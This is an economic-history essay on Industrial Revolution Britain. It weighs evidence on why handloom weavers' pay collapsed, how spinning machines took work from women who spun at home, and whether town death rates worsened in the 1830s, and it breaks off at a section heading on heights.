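The weavers' supporters got some things wrong. In 1835 John Maxwell, a Scottish MP, told the Commons that a weaver in 1797 could buy 281 pounds of flour a week and other necessities, as Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records. The committee's own table implies that he could buy 100 pounds of flour and nothing else. Another speaker said that 800,000 people lived by weaving, while Wood counts 188,000 handloom weavers in cotton in 1835. The larger number may include families and weavers of other fabrics.

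Still, there is good evidence from people with no reason to take the weavers' side. MPs who opposed helping them accepted that they were in severe distress. John Bowring, who voted against the 1835 committee's report, called their condition "most deplorable". A royal commission that began work in the late 1830s took a more critical approach than the committee, but Chapman says it confirmed every detail of Fielden's description of their poverty. Allen's estimates from cloth prices don't rely on weavers' testimony, and they broadly match contemporaries' estimates. The manufacturers who signed petitions, including 45 who signed one from Bolton, are less useful witnesses because they had their own reasons to want a minimum wage. Manufacturers told the committee that rivals who cut wages were undercutting their prices.

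Some of the conflicting evidence measured different things. Mark Phillips, an MP for Manchester, answered Fielden's survey with figures from the overseers, the officials who ran poor relief. In one of the town's four districts, they had counted 275 families out of work in August 1837 and only 76 in mid-December. But the families in Fielden's survey were working their looms and earning very little. A count of the unemployed would have missed most of them, so the overseers' figures do little to refute the survey.

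Other disagreements arose because weavers of different cloths earned very different amounts, and Chapman attributes many of the contradictions in the evidence to this. In the 1835 debate, an MP named Clay said a weaver's family could earn about 25 shillings a week, more than a farm labourer could. That is double the Colne figure for 1833.

### Whether weaving was a skilled trade

Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans at the start of their paper, but later say that weaving was easy to learn and mostly needed little skill. Allen attributes the weavers' high pay in the boom years to the scarcity of their skill. Bowring considered weaving nearly the lowest kind of manufacturing work and said that newcomers, especially the Irish, learned it quickly. He was arguing that Parliament could do nothing for the weavers, so he had a motive to belittle the trade.

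Some handloom weavers can fairly be called skilled. The royal commission divided weavers into four groups by whether their work needed strength, skill, both or neither, and put those with unusual skill in the top group alongside those who needed both. It found that weavers in the top group still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, close to the committee's figure for an ordinary weaver around 1800, while the worst-paid weavers made 5 or 6 shillings.

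The number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, which would have been very unlikely if ordinary weaving had taken years to learn. Their high pay during the boom seems to have come mainly from a sudden demand for weavers that the existing workforce could not meet. High pay of that kind tends to disappear as more people join the trade, whether or not anyone invents a machine.

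### How much of the fall the power loom caused

The main difficulty with blaming the power loom is the timing.

| Year | Power looms | Factory weavers | Handloom weavers | Handloom weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | – | few | 184,000 | 240d |
| 1813 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 212,000 | – |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 11,000 | 240,000 | 99d |
| 1825 | – | 49,000 | 240,000 | – |
| 1831 | – | 56,000 | 240,000 | 75d (1830) |
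| 1833 | at least 100,000 | 75,000 | 213,000 | – |

About 85% of the fall in money pay between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820. Pay for particular cloths fell even earlier. According to Chapman, the price for weaving a standard piece of cambric was 31s 6d in 1800, about 22 shillings in 1810 and 12 shillings in 1820. In another series, given to a committee in 1808, the payment fell from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s in March 1808, when almost nobody was using a power loom.

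By a rough calculation, power looms could at first make little cloth compared with hand weavers. By about 1820 a power loom was roughly as fast as Allen's good hand weaver, who worked 47½ hours a week, but a mill could run the loom for perhaps 78 hours, or six 13-hour days. Each loom therefore did the work of about 1.6 good hand weavers, and the 14,150 looms matched about 23,000 of them, a tenth of the number at work. If the typical weaver produced half as much as a good one, the looms could make about a fifth as much cloth as the hand weavers. In 1813 the figure was at most 4%. By 1833 there were many more looms and they ran faster, so they could probably make about as much cloth as all the remaining hand weavers.

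Estimates of the power loom's advantage over the handloom vary. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian David Landes, who thought that by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Allen's figures imply that at the speed looms reached in 1822, a weaver with an assistant and two power looms would have produced a little under four times as much as a good hand weaver. Maxwell also told the Commons that the power loom had a fourfold advantage.

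Something else must therefore have cut pay before 1820, and overcrowding is the best candidate. The number of handloom weavers grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820. Joining the trade made sense for much of that time, since weavers earned more than factory workers until 1815. Turner's *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver*, a local history of the Blackburn area, describes merchants undercutting one another to get rid of surplus cloth and paying weavers less as a result. Weavers then worked longer hours to make up the loss, which put still more cloth on the market, as one MP pointed out in 1835.

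A small fall in the price of cloth could cut a weaver's pay sharply, because yarn made up most of the price. In Allen's data for 1800–1814, a standard piece of printing cloth sold for 279 pence and contained yarn worth about 189, which left 90 for the weaver and the manufacturer. If the price of the cloth fell by 30 pence, or 11%, and yarn cost the same, that 90 pence would shrink by a third. The first power looms may have hurt weavers in this way even though the looms made little cloth. But the growing number of weavers must have added more cloth than the machines did.

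Trade slumps made matters worse. In 1811, a Commons committee considering petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Scotland blamed the weavers' distress on falling sales of cotton goods (Hansard, *On Petition of Several Weavers*). The committee on the 1834–35 petitions found that the biggest pay cuts came in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. Chapman argues that war, taxes and bad harvests cannot fully explain the weavers' decline, because they hurt other workers too and the decline got worse after the war ended in 1815. The cotton industry as a whole was not shrinking, since by Chapman's figures imports of raw cotton rose by 93% between 1811 and 1821 and by 85% over the next ten years.

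The power loom's effect is easier to see after 1820. After the slump of 1816–17, the Colne family's earnings recovered to almost 29 shillings in 1818, and they were still about 28 in 1821. They then fell to 19 shillings by 1825, while trade was good and the number of factory weavers more than quadrupled. In the slump of 1826 they fell to about 12 shillings, and they never rose above 15 for the rest of the series. These figures cover only one district, but they fit the account in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, an 1827 report to Parliament by the Select Committee on Emigration. The committee said that growing trade had at first absorbed most of the people whom the machines put out of work, until a slump and the power loom hit the weavers together. It saw little hope that a revival in trade would bring their work back.

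Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped to bring about the power loom. He bases this on the return he calculated for a mill with 100 looms, using costs reconstructed in John Lyons's doctoral thesis. Investors wanted 10–15% a year. At the cloth prices of 1800–1814, a power loom could earn that at 36 to 38 shuttle passes a minute, provided the mill also had a machine to prepare the warp. Horrocks's loom very nearly reached that speed. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, a piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and a loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to break even. Allen thinks mills would not have reached that speed until 1822, and that without the weavers' boom perhaps nobody would have paid for the development work in between.

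He supports this with evidence from Ulster, where linen manufacturers still relied on hand weavers in the 1840s, although a power loom could weave linen after minor changes. They began to switch in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed up wages. This is good evidence that wages affected whether manufacturers adopted the loom, but weaker evidence that nobody would have invented it at lower wages, since they were choosing whether to buy a machine that already existed.

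If Allen's model is right, it also helps explain why the power loom spread slowly before the 1820s. Once weavers' pay dropped, manufacturers saved less by replacing them. Kennedy, a manufacturer, wrote in 1819 that it was "still problematical" whether the saving in labour covered the cost of power and machinery. An older general history, *The Industrial Revolution*, likewise says that hand weavers of cheap cloth were paid so little that machines saved employers almost nothing. The biggest increase in power looms came in 1824 and 1825, soon after Richard Roberts's faster loom of 1822.

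It seems likely that overcrowding and slumps did most of the harm to weavers before 1820, and that the power loom then prevented a recovery and ended the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson give the power loom a larger role in the 1810s. They think the weavers' distress probably influenced the economist David Ricardo, who decided around 1821 that machinery could harm workers. The timing suggests that Ricardo mostly saw the effects of overcrowding and slumps, and that the power loom's main effects came later.

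### Why weavers stayed

According to Allen, building labourers in Lancashire earned about the same as handloom weavers around 1770, but three or four times as much by the middle of the nineteenth century. There were still 240,000 handloom weavers in 1831, although a gap that large should have drawn them into other work.

One reason is that there were too few other jobs. In 1820, factory weaving had jobs for fewer than 5% of handloom weavers. Bythell says that few weavers left before factory work in the cotton districts expanded in the 1820s. The Emigration Committee found other trades too full to take them. Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had too many workers and that trade unions were keeping newcomers out to protect their members' pay.

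Most of the new jobs also went to other people. Chapman reports that nearly all the first power-loom weavers were women, helped by children, and that men usually worked only at preparing the warp. Young men began to move into the work some years later. In the 1837 debate, an MP named Hindley said that weavers applied in vain for factory work for themselves and their families, while government agents were arranging factory contracts for farm labourers.

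Landes blamed the weavers' obstinacy, saying they would not give up their independence for better pay under factory discipline. Weavers certainly valued that independence. Another MP in the 1837 debate noted that they could choose their own hours and work at home with their families. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, wrote that weavers resisted the factory until poverty wore them down. But a dislike of factories cannot account for the people Hindley described, who had asked for factory work and failed to get it. That dislike probably mattered most in the early years, when weavers still earned a tolerable living and had some choice.

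Poverty kept people at the loom. According to Chapman, when whole villages switched from cotton to linen, some weavers could not follow because they could not spare a few days to learn the work or find 20 shillings to refit a loom. Some owed their employers for advances on wages. Hungry and discouraged weavers worked less well, and the most alert left first, which made those who remained less attractive to other employers.

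Many weavers in the countryside were also tied to a few acres, for which they paid high rents, partly from their weaving. The Emigration Committee thought rural weavers suffered more than those in the towns. Chapman says they also had to pay local taxes towards the relief of other weavers, and that pride kept many from asking for relief themselves.

Manufacturers also had a use for cheap hand weavers. A mill owner had to keep power looms running to cover their cost, as Kennedy complained, but could stop sending yarn to a cottage at almost no expense. Turner says that manufacturers with power looms went on employing hand weavers and laid them off first when trade was bad. The hand trade therefore survived partly because manufacturers could expand or cut it as demand changed.

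### Requests for help

Weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage several times. A committee unanimously rejected the idea in 1808. A committee in 1811 also refused direct payments, saying they would raise expectations without limit. Weavers struck in 1808 and 1818. In April 1826, with the cotton trade in a slump and food prices rising, crowds in east Lancashire spent four days destroying power looms. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, an article on the uprising, estimates that half to three quarters of the area's 60,000 handloom weavers had too little work or none. It describes the attacks as an appeal to the government, since the crowds aimed to destroy only the looms.

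The Emigration Committee proposed sending weavers to North America. It estimated that £75,000 would settle just over 1,200 families, or between six and seven thousand people. That is about £60 a family, almost four years of a weaver's pay in 1830, and the plan would have helped only a small fraction of the weavers.

In 1835 the committee on the weavers' petitions recommended a minimum wage. Only 25 of its 67 members attended when it adopted the report, and 15 voted in favour. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, objected that a fixed wage would not remove any of the causes of distress the committee had listed, which included machinery, taxes and exports of British yarn to foreign weavers. Bowring warned that making hand-woven cloth more expensive would increase investment in power looms. Supporters of a minimum wage bill answered that it was a temporary relief and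 that Parliament already protected landowners and distillers from foreign competition. The government opposed the bill, and it went no further.

Bowring's objection was serious by 1835, because machines could by then have replaced much of the hand trade. It would have been weaker in 1808, when there were very few power looms. But if Allen is right about why the power loom was profitable, a higher legal wage then might have encouraged manufacturers to install the machines sooner.

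### What became of the weavers and their children

The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. Thompson argued that the occupation disappeared because weavers died, many of them early, and nobody replaced them. Other historians have disputed both his dates and his explanation. The Open University article argues that he was right about early deaths, but adds that historians have done surprisingly little archival work to test the claim.

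Death and retirement probably cannot explain all of the decline. If weavers in 1831 had been spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60, all had stopped at 60, and nobody had joined, about 126,000 would have been left in 1850. Ordinary deaths before 60 would have reduced that to perhaps 95,000, but Wood's estimate for 1850 is 40,000. Unless tens of thousands more died early, many weavers must have found other work. Bowring said that the committee had heard evidence of many moving to power looms. The factories could not have taken everyone, because they added 144,000 jobs of all kinds between 1831 and 1850, while the hand trade lost 200,000 people.

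The children had better prospects than their parents. Lyons's 1989 study of Lancashire weaving families, *Family Response to Economic Decline*, examines how they coped as their earnings fell. Acemoglu and Johnson cite it for the finding that women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. A family could therefore have had a father earning 6 shillings a week at the handloom and a daughter earning more in the mill. Her wages would have made up for only part of the household's loss, since he had once earned a pound a week. Weekly earnings per weaver can also overstate how poor some families were, because they leave out what other family members earned.

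The damage also reached weavers in India, whom British wage series do not cover. Bowring told the Commons that the East India Company had once received six to eight million pieces of Indian cotton cloth a year and now took almost none. American purchases had fallen from nearly 800,000 pieces in 1800 to fewer than 4,000 in 1830. He said many weavers around Dacca, in Bengal, had starved and most of the rest had gone into farming. Bowring blamed cheap British cloth alone, but Britain had also shut out Indian cloth with tariffs, which Chapman puts at 85% on plain calico in 1813. But those tariffs cannot explain the lost sales in America, so British competition probably did much of the harm.

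In Britain, the end of handloom weaving raised average pay in the cotton industry. Suppose that handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week and factory workers 120 pence in both 1831 and 1850. Given the actual numbers employed in each job, the industry's average pay would still have risen from 95 pence to 115, more than a fifth, because a larger share of its workers were in factories by 1850.

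## What happened to the women who spun by hand?

The cheap machine-made yarn that set off the weavers' boom also took work away from the women who had spun yarn at home. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain spun for pay around 1770, almost three times the number of handloom cotton weavers at their peak. By the 1830s factories had taken over spinning entirely. Schneider argues that much of the country still had too little other work for women, but some economic historians doubt that machines caused large-scale unemployment in this period.

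### How many people spun

The manufacturer Radcliffe wrote that when his family lost most of its land, the men took up weaving and the women and boys prepared and spun fibre, as was usual at the time. Nobody counted hand spinners, but historians can estimate their number by dividing the amount of fibre Britain spun in a year by the amount one spinner could spin in that time.

According to *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, by Humphries and Schneider, the historian Craig Muldrew's pioneering 2012 estimate was that spinning occupied more than a million women and children by 1750 and often brought in more than a third of a poor family's income. Humphries and Schneider agree that spinning employed huge numbers but think he overstated what it paid. Several of his wage figures come from pamphlets by people with a stake in the wool trade. He also took a rate of 3 pence a pound from a 1588 document,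 which they read as giving 1.4 pence for one type of cloth and 2 pence for another. Their own figures, from business records, farm accounts and spinning schools, show low pay that rose little before the machines arrived.

The estimates also depend on how fast a woman could spin. Allen assumes she spun a pound of cotton in a full day, or more than seven miles of yarn at the coarseness usual in Lancashire. Humphries and Schneider think 0.417 pounds is more realistic. Maw and colleagues settle on half a pound, citing a writer who in 1780 described Lancashire women taking a long day to prepare, spin and reel 5,040 yards, less than three miles. If women spun more slowly, Britain needed more spinners to make the same cloth, so lower estimates of their speed imply that each family lost less income but more families lost it.

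In their 2018 article, Humphries and Schneider estimated that Britain needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750. Many spinners worked part time, so the actual number must have been higher. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), the working-paper version of Schneider's study, put spinners at up to 20% of women and children around 1770. The published article gives 8% of the whole population, which Schneider calls conservative, and puts the figure implied by Muldrew's research at perhaps 10% of the English population. A million spinners in 1750 would have been about a sixth of the people in England, well above both of those shares. Part of the difference is probably that some estimates count everyone who spun at some point in the year, while others count only steady workers.

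### How far the machines outran the wheel

The usual comparison exaggerates the change for most spinners. It is between the more than 50,000 hours needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton by hand and the 300 hours needed by about 1795. Maw and colleagues trace the hand-spinning figure to Harold Catling, a historian of the spinning mule. The figure is for a very fine yarn that nobody in Britain made before the mule, so Catling had to base it on the speed of Indian spinners. Maw and colleagues instead estimated how much yarn of more ordinary quality each worker could make in a day, measured in hanks of 840 yards.

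| Method | Period | Hanks per worker per day | Compared with the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning wheel | 1760s | 8 | 1 |
| Jenny | 1770s | 26 | 3 times |
| Water frame | 1770s | 51 | 6 times |
| Hand-powered mule | 1770s | 40 | 5 times |
| Jenny | 1790s | 74 | 9 times |
| Water frame | 1790s | 92 | 12 times |
| Hand-powered mule | 1790s | 141 | 18 times |
| Throstle (an improved water frame) | early 1830s | 761 | 95 times |
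| Power-assisted mule | early 1830s | 828 | 104 times |

The water frame and the mule also made finer yarn than the wheel, so the table somewhat understates their advantage. The first machines multiplied output by less than their number of spindles, because each spindle made at most two hanks a day, compared with eight on a hand wheel.

If labour had been the only cost, a woman at a wheel could have matched the price of jenny yarn in the 1770s by accepting a third of her old rate. By the 1790s she would have had to accept between a ninth and an eighteenth, and by the early 1830s about a hundredth. Machines cost money too, so the pressure on pay was weaker, but it explains why low pay often came before the loss of work. In Huntingdonshire in 1793, according to a report quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, women and children could find constant work spinning, but it was a "very indifferent"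 employment. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, according to the same history, machines were driving out the less skilled spinners, and the rest had to spin finer thread, which took longer, for the same pay per pound.

Machines replaced hand spinning first in cotton, because it was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and then in wool and flax. According to one account of a cotton district, almost every hand wheel there was out of use by 1788.

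### The evidence for lost work

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could find. These contain over 2,200 observations, according to the working-paper version. Three surveys matter most. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England three times around 1770 and collected reports from correspondents. Frederick Eden published a three-volume study of the poor in 1797. In the early 1830s a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish support for people who could not support themselves, sent questions to parishes across the country.

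Around 1770 women could find work almost everywhere, and Young recorded spinning in more than half of the places he described. Eden covered fewer places and found only a handful where women's work was scarce or seasonal. Work was scarcer by the time parishes replied to the Poor Law commission. Of 1,563 parishes, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 14% reported none, and 19%, including some from the first two groups, reported seasonal work. Between 48% and 67% of parishes therefore described a shortage of some kind. The commission had not asked about spinning, but a number of parishes mentioned its disappearance.

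Some parishes that answered in the 1830s were not places Young had described, so some of the change could reflect differences between places. Schneider therefore matched the locations that appear in both surveys. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, more than 40% had spinning, and only one reported that women's work was scarce or irregular. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than 20% said that work was seasonal.

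The reports from the 1790s are more mixed. By 1791 jennies had made spinners uneasy at Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary in Devon, but had little effect on the trade. At Kendal in the north-west, complaints about machine spinning died down. At Reading, spinning work was plentiful and well paid in 1793 but harder to get soon afterwards. The wheel spinners of wool and flax probably had another decade or two before machines reached them, which would explain why Eden found so little trouble. The working paper dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

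### Why the mills did not make up for it

Spinning machines created factory jobs that, in the 1790s, probably paid about twice the average that hand spinners had earned over the century. But the machines needed far fewer people to make the same amount of yarn. Maw and colleagues estimate that in 1850 about 185,000 workers turned some 600 million pounds of raw cotton into yarn. Hand spinning that cotton would have taken more than five and a half million people, at a rate of 94 pounds a year per worker, counting the women who prepared the fibre.

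Less than 1% of the population worked in the new factory jobs in 1851, and most of them were men and boys, so Schneider concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have needed other work. The 1% figure seems to cover only spinning.

The early mills were also far from most hand spinners. Humphries and Schneider point out that they stood beside fast rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. Their owners wanted women and children but had little work for husbands or fathers, so families had no reason to move there. Many owners filled the jobs with orphans whom parishes sent as apprentices. Later mills ran on steam and clustered in towns, where the mule spinners were mostly men.

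Women and girls who spun at home could also do other work. In a complaint from about 1794 in Fordham University's online collection of historical documents, a writer objected to girls working together in one room from morning till night. A girl at her mother's wheel, the writer said, also lit the fire, nursed the younger children and gleaned after the harvest. She could not have done these tasks while working at a mill forty miles away, however well it paid.

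### Losing part of a living

Few women had a single occupation, so very few went from full employment to none. Suppose a woman spins for 180 days a year at 4 pence a day and works on a farm for 60 days at 6 pence. She earns 720 pence from spinning and 360 from the farm. If the spinning work disappears, she loses two thirds of her income, but a visitor at harvest would still find her at work. Economists call this underemployment, which means having some work but less than one wants. It was especially hard on spinners because they had relied on spinning in the months when farms did not need them.

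When women lost spinning work, their whole families lost income. If spinning had brought in a third of a family's income, as Muldrew estimates for poor families, and nothing replaced it, the remaining earnings would have had to rise by half to make up for it. Between 1780 and 1840, the average real wage rose by 12% on Feinstein's original index and 46.5% on Clark's. If the family's remaining earnings had kept up with that average, it would have ended the period about 25% poorer on Feinstein's figures and 2% poorer on Clark's. Muldrew's estimate of a third may be too high if he overstated spinners' pay. The standard wage series largely leave out this loss because they mostly track the pay of people at work.

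Many of these families turned to the parish. In 1795 Berkshire magistrates met in Speenhamland and agreed to top up labourers' wages according to the price of bread and family size, a scheme that other counties copied. *The Industrial Revolution* lists the decline of spinning and a shortage of wool as part of the background to that decision, and adds that the magistrates probably thought the trouble would pass.

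Some scholars think women left paid work in this period because they preferred housework or leisure, or because their husbands earned enough for them to stay at home. In *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, Humphries and Schneider (2021) reply that spinning disappeared before men's earnings had risen much. They argue that the male breadwinner family, in which a husband's wage supports everyone, began partly because women lost work, and that families came to treat it as an ideal only afterwards. The timing supports them, since all the main wage series are roughly flat up to 1815, but it cannot show how many women would have given up paid work anyway once wages rose. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is probably one important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

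In 1780 Parliament looked into the distress that spinning machines were causing in Lancashire and did nothing. Humphries and Schneider think it accepted the spinners' losses partly because cheap yarn was raising the earnings of male weavers. A booklet published the same year proposed taxing the machines, which Schneider suggests may be the first proposal for a tax on automation.

### What the parish replies cannot prove

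The 1,563 parishes were only about a tenth of those in England and Wales. The 34% is a share of parishes, with a village of 200 people counted the same as a town of 5,000, so the share of women who were short of work could have been higher or lower. Most replies came from parish officers, clergymen and landowners, who were answering questions about the cost of poor relief and had views on it. Young had asked different questions sixty years earlier, which may explain some of the change between the two surveys.

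The replies also don't record what happened to particular spinners. A woman who was 20 when Young visited would have been in her eighties by the time the commission wrote to her parish. The replies are evidence that her daughters and granddaughters could not find the kind of work she had done, but not that she never worked again.

The hardest problem is identifying the cause. Humphries and Schneider note that spinning disappeared just as grain farms were also hiring fewer people. The introduction to *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850*, Ivy Pinchbeck's 1930 history, describes how enclosure (the conversion of common land into private farms) took away grazing and firewood that women had used to support their families. More of them then had to look for day labour where it was scarce. Verdon (2002), in *The rural labour market in the early nineteenth century*, used the same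 Poor Law replies to map women's and children's work by region, including haymaking, weeding and harvesting. These jobs are seasonal, so a parish might report seasonal work simply because it was a farming parish.

The matched places show that spinning vanished where it had once existed, but they combine places where Young had noted spinning with places where he had not. If work became equally scarce in both, farming would look like the main cause. If it became much scarcer in the spinning places, the evidence that the machines were to blame would be stronger. The parishes that mentioned spinning without being asked are good evidence that local people linked the shortage of work to the loss of spinning, but they don't show how much of the shortage the machines caused.

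### The case for doubt

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, accept that machines caused great distress among some workers but say that large-scale technological unemployment did not occur. They cite an earlier book by Joel Mokyr, whom Schneider names as a leading sceptic, for this claim. They add that workers' leaders complained about long hours in the mills, which would be odd if the main problem had been a lack of work. They describe the transition as largely a matter of one generation. They also argue that machinery raised the demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and eventually for workers in entirely new industries.

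The domestic workers they discuss are handloom weavers and frame knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated machines. Adding the spinners weakens several of their points. Mill workers in Lancashire could be working too many hours while women in Suffolk had too few. Mechanics, supervisors and accountants were almost always men. And if the effects lasted from the 1780s to the 1830s, they lasted longer than one generation. But Schneider cannot say how many spinners stayed out of work, and agrees that some must have found jobs outside the textile factories. The parish replies also do not show technological unemployment in the sense of a fall in the total demand for labour across the country.

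Evidence from the north gives some support to an older view that growing trade soon employed the people whom machines displaced. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the West Riding of Yorkshire had work for everyone available in 1791, and employers in Halifax had to pay spinners high rates, partly because cotton mills were competing for them. But the same history says that changes in the wool trade, including its move to the West Riding, left thousands of families in the rural south in great poverty. Both can be true because a spinner in Berkshire gained nothing from high wages in Halifax unless she could move there.

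*The Industrial Revolution* called the move of spinning out of cottages the step in mechanising cloth-making with the most important social effects, and historians of women's work have written about it since at least Pinchbeck. Schneider complains that economic historians mostly passed over it. The loss could look minor because women combined several kinds of work and left fewer records than men, and nobody had tried to measure it because there were no statistics. Schneider also says the case is unusual, because few technologies have replaced an occupation that employed so many people or raised output per worker so much.

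## Did health and working conditions get worse?

A real wage index leaves out how long people lived, how many hours they worked, and whether they could decide when to work, so historians have tried to measure each of these separately. Large industrial towns were very unhealthy, although towns had been even deadlier before the mills, and historians disagree about whether they got worse again in the 1830s. Men probably worked more hours a year in 1800 than in 1760, and more children went out to work. The evidence from people's heights is weaker than it once seemed. Many of these harms fell on people whom the machines had not replaced, since most hand spinners and many handloom weavers lived outside the big towns.

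### Death rates in towns and in the country

Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed as they were. Deaths of small children pull it down sharply, so a life expectancy of 28 does not mean adults usually died at 28. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, calculated it for the central districts of seven large English towns in 1838–44, soon after official registration of deaths began. The figures for later decades come from Szreter and Mooney (1998), *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*.

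| Town | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 43 |
| Newcastle | 35 | 34 | 34 | 42 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 34 | 33 | 39 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 37 | 36 | 44 |
| Average | 33 | 33 | 33 | 39 |

The gap in death rates between town and country was widest for young children. Going by Davenport's rates for 1838–44, about 47% of children in central Liverpool died before age five, compared with 17% in a largely rural part of Devon. The Liverpool figure is probably a little too high, because parents there often failed to register births. Crowding made much less difference to the death rates of adults aged 25 to 64.

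Eighteenth-century towns were less healthy than the industrial towns of the nineteenth century. Around 1750, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies in London died in their first year, compared with 236 in Liverpool in 1838–44. Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, reports that London Quakers, a fairly prosperous group, had a life expectancy as low as 21 years in 1700–49. National life expectancy then improved until about 1820, through the first decades of mechanisation, partly because inoculation and later vaccination brought smallpox under control. After that, it stopped improving for about fifty years.

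### The dispute about the 1830s

Szreter and Mooney argued in 1998 that the large towns suffered a mortality crisis. They estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, after a sharp fall from the 1820s. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that the fast-growing towns lacked established local governments and that ratepayers did not want to pay for water, drains or decent housing.

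The demographic historian Bob Woods thought that town death rates rose only modestly. Diseases such as measles break out more often in larger populations, so some increase was likely however well a town was run. He also pointed out that national life expectancy can fall simply because people move to towns. Between 1801 and 1851, the share of people in England living in towns rose from roughly 30% to 50%. If life expectancy had stayed at 45 in the country and 33 in the towns, that shift alone would have lowered the national average from about 41 to 39. Since the actual average held steady, Woods concluded that the towns must have been getting healthier.

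Davenport's work has weakened the case for a mortality crisis in the 1830s and 1840s. For the 1830s, Szreter and Mooney relied entirely on burial records from Glasgow. For the 1840s, they used official life tables that put life expectancy at 25.7 years in Liverpool and 25.3 in Manchester. Neither figure is comparable with later ones, because the Liverpool table used deaths from a single year and the Manchester table covered only the inner part of the district. Davenport used seven years of deaths and consistent boundaries, and got 27 years for Liverpool and 28 for Manchester.

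These corrections cannot show whether death rates rose between the 1820s and the 1830s, because there is no good evidence for the large English towns before 1838. Davenport therefore compared eight smaller parishes, where historians had linked baptisms, marriages and burials into family histories, with the registration districts around them. In 1825–37, an average of 76 out of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth. In 1838–44, the average was 96. The rate also rose in rural places such as Morchard Bishop in Devon. Deaths at the same ages rose in Stockholm too, though the city barely grew in those decades.

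Davenport attributes much of this to scarlet fever, which seems to have become more lethal in the 1830s. Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*, called the explanation "entirely unconvincing". They said the disease had no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and its greatest effect in the 1850s, at least a decade too late. Davenport replied in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, using their method and still finding no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy. The paper also presented new evidence that scarlet fever was already a major cause of death among children by the late 1830s.

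Scarlet fever probably explains only part of the rise. It caused about 7% of deaths at ages one to four in Manchester and Glasgow in the 1830s and early 1840s. If its share was similar in the eight parishes, and if all of those deaths were additional, it would account for about a third of the increase there. But Davenport's argument about the towns is stronger. The evidence for a collapse in the 1830s comes from one Scottish city, and the series that begins in 1838 is flat. Both sides agree that the large towns saw no sustained improvement until the 1870s.

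### Machines and drains

The most mechanised towns did not, on the whole, have the highest death rates, which is evidence against the idea that machines themselves were killing people in the towns. Liverpool, the deadliest, was mainly a port, and Bristol, an older port that grew slowly, had worse mortality in 1838–44 than the textile town of Bradford. Manchester fits the idea better. But cholera, which spreads through dirty water, was mild in most textile towns in 1849 and severe in Hull and Liverpool. Liverpool also took in large numbers of desperately ill refugees from the Irish famine in 1846 and 1847.

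The machines harmed health indirectly. Once mills ran on steam, they clustered in towns, and children died in towns without proper drains or clean water. Local governments could have prevented some of these deaths. Szreter and Mooney credit the later improvement mostly to public health measures that began in earnest in the late 1860s. Factories kept growing while death rates fell, which is good evidence that they could have grown without such high mortality.

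Losing mill work could also be dangerous. In the early 1860s the American Civil War cut off raw cotton supplies, and many Lancashire mills stopped. According to *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, a study of public spending in English cities, life expectancy dipped in Liverpool, Manchester and Salford during this "cotton famine", although infant mortality did not follow the same pattern.

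Town death rates are poor evidence about displaced workers. Few of the Suffolk women who lost their spinning work moved to Manchester, so most were not exposed to its air. Their families' health would have suffered through poverty, which these figures do not measure.

### How much higher town wages could make up for

Town employers generally paid more than rural ones, and economists often treat part of the difference as compensation for unpleasant or dangerous conditions. That part is hard to estimate because some of the extra pay only covered higher rents and some reflected a shortage of workers. But it is possible to estimate roughly how much it could affect the national average.

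If town workers could buy 15% more than country workers after paying their higher rents, and the share of people in towns rose from 30% to 50%, migration alone would raise the national average real wage by about 3%. With a 30% premium, the rise would be between 5% and 6%. On Crafts's figures, the purchasing power of average earnings rose by 36% between 1800 and 1850. So even if the whole premium only compensated people for living in a town, subtracting it would remove only a small part of the gain. The calculation leaves out people who already lived in towns, who would also have needed compensation if conditions there got worse.

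A more serious objection is that adults earned the premium while young children bore most of the risk. At the death rates of 1838–44, a couple with six babies could expect three of them to die before the age of five in central Liverpool, compared with one in rural Devon. Parents may have known little about this difference when they moved, and their children had no say.

### What people's heights show

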